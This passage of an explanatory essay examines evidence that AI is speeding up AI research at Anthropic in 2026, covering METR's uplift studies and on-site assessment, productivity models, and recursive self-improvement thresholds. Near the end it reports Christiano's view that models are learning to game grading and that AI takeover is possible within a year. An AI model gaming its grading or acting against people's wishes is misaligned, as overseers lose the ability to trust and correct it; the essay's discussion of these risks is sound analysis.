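METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, even though METR paid them $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose themselves. The original study had paid $150, so the lower rate probably also discouraged some people. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly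 assigned to be done without AI. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up, and one that it cuts from 20 hours to two. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, making the developer almost twice as fast. If the developer keeps the 20-hour task out of the experiment, the experiment finds no effect. This kind of experiment therefore becomes less informative as AI becomes more useful.

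### From code to research

*When AI builds itself*, from the AI developer Anthropic, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

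Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much the extra code helps a researcher. If *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of time that the researcher spent coding before AI, a simple economic model gives

$$\text{productivity gain} = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

This estimate assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. It also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, but changing this has little effect. The estimate is 2.75 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.91 at 2. At 0.5, code is a poor substitute for other work, so researchers would have moved time away from coding as AI sped it up. To still produce eight times as much code, they would have needed AI to make coding about 23 times as fast, which would have left them much more time for everything else.

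The quality of the code matters more. In METR's first experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is wordier by the same factor, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the productivity gain is around twofold. Researchers may also be writing programs that they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5-fold, and notes that others at METR disagree.

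Even a true gain of 2.5 wouldn't make the whole laboratory 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs chips. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. Applying it to Kwa's estimate gives a very different impression from the original eightfold increase:

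| Quantity | Estimate for Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 times as much |
| Output per researcher | 2.5 times as much |
| Pace of research on the same chips | 1.7 times as fast |
| Share of that pace that depends on AI | 40 percent |

By this formula, researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research.

Anthropic's staff thought they had already passed that level. In March 2026, the company asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites Greenblatt's much lower estimate of 1.6 times.

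METR had criticized an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the wording of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low, but thought the survey gave little support for that conclusion. It added that the argument didn't account for the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation, which matters most for the crossover.

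### Research that AI does by itself

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can run a research project, in this case on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

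Models' ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, then asked Claude models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time. The figure for Opus 4.5, a model five months older, was 51 percent. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the improvement between models is more informative than the 64 percent itself.

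Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This figure measures how much of the work AI does, not how much it contributes to progress. If doing more of one research task could not make up for doing less of another, AI that did only this 26 percent would make a laboratory at most 1.35 times as fast.

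### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

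Scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave a ratio of 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

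METR's overall estimate, a doubled pace with about 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI, doesn't mean that AI caused 80 percent of the progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, AI added 0.8, and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it. The speed-up factor is then 2/1.2, which matches the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues inferred. The same calculation for other values shows how uncertain the distance to the crossover is:

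| New pace compared with the old | AI's share of the acceleration | Speed-up factor | Share of progress that depends on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80 percent | 1.2 | 18 percent |
| 2 | 50 percent | 1.3 | 25 percent |
| 2 | 80 percent | 1.7 | 40 percent |
| 3 | 80 percent | 2.1 | 53 percent |

Across METR's plausible range, Anthropic could be well short of a speed-up factor of 2 or slightly past it. The true factors are probably a little higher than calculated, because the calculation treats the old pace as progress without AI, when AI was already helping somewhat by 2025.

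Anthropic says it redacted most of METR's best evidence because the information could speed up other developers. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and progress on vaguer ones may be slower. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but much of that analysis is redacted too.

The difference between "nearly 2" and "2" matters for Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company had passed that level.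 METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. She argues that if AI has really doubled the pace of progress, it must be making researchers far more than twice as productive:

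1. Capability comes from better software and larger training runs. AI speeds up only the software, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Software research needs experiments as well as labour. If they matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that factor, which is four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing. She guesses that it is now around ten.

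Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12, much higher than Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the spring. By Cotra's reasoning, a gain of 2.5 would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast if software and training runs contributed equally. Either Claude became much more helpful over the summer, some of these assumptions are wrong, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR believes.

### Other reasons for faster progress

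Public tests also show fast progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the latest update to METR's time horizons, found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Until 2024 it had doubled about every seven months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The shorter doubling time shows that progress is faster but doesn't explain why.

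Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for when the change happened. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on each of four measures and checked how well they predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures (Epoch AI's general index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests) but not on the fourth, a programming test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

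Two straight lines fit the three measures best, one for ordinary language models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Developers introduced reasoning models in 2024, when AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code, so AI-assisted research contributed little to that acceleration. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, before the change, so the steeper trend for reasoning models may explain some of the faster pace since October 2025. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

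In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview seemed to make six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index, and Todd considered several explanations. The result might have been a fluke, Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or it might have used an unusually large training run that it couldn't keep repeating. Todd found these more plausible than a feedback loop. METR's later study weakens them, because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. The high scores also continued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could still suggest a single jump at Mythos, but the unreleased models don't fit this explanation.

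However, experiments also use chips, separately from training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments. Allowing for these extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below half. Greenblatt's formula shows roughly why. If labour and compute for experiments grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the combined effect, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent.

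Other companies designed and manufactured the extra chips, though AI arguably contributed by making them worth buying. If Tadepalli is right, less than a quarter of Anthropic's progress depends on AI at METR's central estimate of the pace, and the crossover is further away than the headline figure suggests.

### How strong the feedback is

A laboratory could reach a speed-up factor of 2 without starting self-sustaining acceleration. If AI doubled the pace of research once and stopped getting more helpful, progress would stay at the new pace for a while, then slow down as ideas became harder to find. Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on how much each gain in AI adds to the next.

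*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* writes this condition with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 percent. Let *A* be the efficiency of the algorithms, *C* the capability of the AI and *D* the rate at which researchers and AI improve the algorithms. With the number of people and chips fixed, progress accelerates if

$$\varepsilon_{D,A} + \varepsilon_{D,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

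The first term is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, which is low if good ideas are running out. The product is the feedback through AI, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and so help it find better algorithms. With made-up values of 0.4 for the direct effect and 0.5 for the feedback, the sum is 0.9 and growth slows down. If AI became more useful for research and the feedback rose to 0.7, the sum would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate. In the standard research equation, the direct effect is 1 − β and the feedback is λ, so the sum is above 1 when *r* is above 1.

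The paper then makes a rough estimate using Epoch AI's index. For an acceleration to continue, each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain per point has been about 9 percent. Over ten points, which took about five months in 2026, 9 percent compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity and 15 percent to a fourfold gain. By this estimate AI development was below the threshold, though the paper adds that the gain per point has been rising.

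The estimate relies on what engineers report about their own productivity, so it shares the weaknesses of those reports. Naam used the same model and found a much larger shortfall. In a note published by METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose". They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, such as shortages of data or compute for experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues agree that AI hasn't reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

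*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the condition as a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. As with Yudkowsky's *k*, the threshold is 1.

For example, suppose an improvement adds 10 percent to the pace of research. With a reproduction number of 0.8, it adds 8 percent in the next cycle, then 6.4 percent, and so on toward zero. With a reproduction number of 1.2, it adds 12 percent, then 14.4 percent, then 17.3 percent. The two cases look alike at first, as do the curves for different values of *r*. The paper concludes that a system could become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration, and that very fast progress can happen without self-amplification. METR's finding that progress has doubled therefore doesn't show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

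Sharing between companies can also push the number above 1. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 alone, and each passes half of its effect to the other, their combined number is 0.7 + 0.35, or 1.05. The industry would then accelerate even though neither laboratory could alone. This would fit Hanson's picture better than Bostrom's, because a laboratory that stopped sharing would fall back below 1.

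Davidson checked METR's findings against each part of the feedback loop. He now thinks more capable AI adds much more research labour than he had believed. The doubled pace also counts against the strictest bottleneck views, though shortages of computing power could still appear later, when progress is faster. He learned least about how much capability a given amount of research effort produces, which is mostly what the dispute over *r* is about.

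### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment led several people to expect a much faster takeoff. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. The extrapolation assumes that AI development is already above the threshold or soon will be.

Christiano reached a similar view in a series of talks and interviews. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano sees AI on pace for very rapid progress, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to 12 months, and wants developers to pause. A takeover that soon would come without the gradual economic transformation he predicted in 2018. For it to happen, AI systems would have to act against people's wishes as well as become highly capable. According to *Forbes Australia*, he expects this because training rewards models for high scores rather than for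 actually helping, and they are learning to game the grading. Someone who agreed with him about speed but expected better training could predict a fast takeoff without a takeover.

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. AI already does well in mathematics at trying a huge number of ideas and combining results from neighbouring fields, and he assumes that AI research rewards the same kind of work. In mathematics, people also want new concepts and theories, but an AI company mainly wants to know which training method works best. His example is the transformer. Researchers already knew most of what they needed to invent it, and one of them told him that somebody could have done so two years earlier.

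Patel also assumes that automated research would compress so much progress into one year that AI would soon excel at everything else, the step Reed questions.

Patel quotes an objection from Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability. That is a strong reply about mathematics, but in AI research someone has to decide which ideas deserve an expensive test, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI designed for them were useful. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised by such results on open-ended tasks.

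Sceptics can also answer with Tadepalli's argument about chips, which applies even if AI develops excellent judgement. In Greenblatt's formula, making research ten times as fast on the same chips takes about 66 times as much labour. Tripling the chips for experiments, with the same labour, makes research only 1.6 times as fast. A tenfold acceleration within a year would therefore need a huge further increase in AI's contribution. Cotra and Patel think this could happen, because that contribution has grown so quickly in 2026. Tadepalli's analysis suggests that extra chips explain much of the acceleration so far, and a laboratory can't copy chips the way it copies software.
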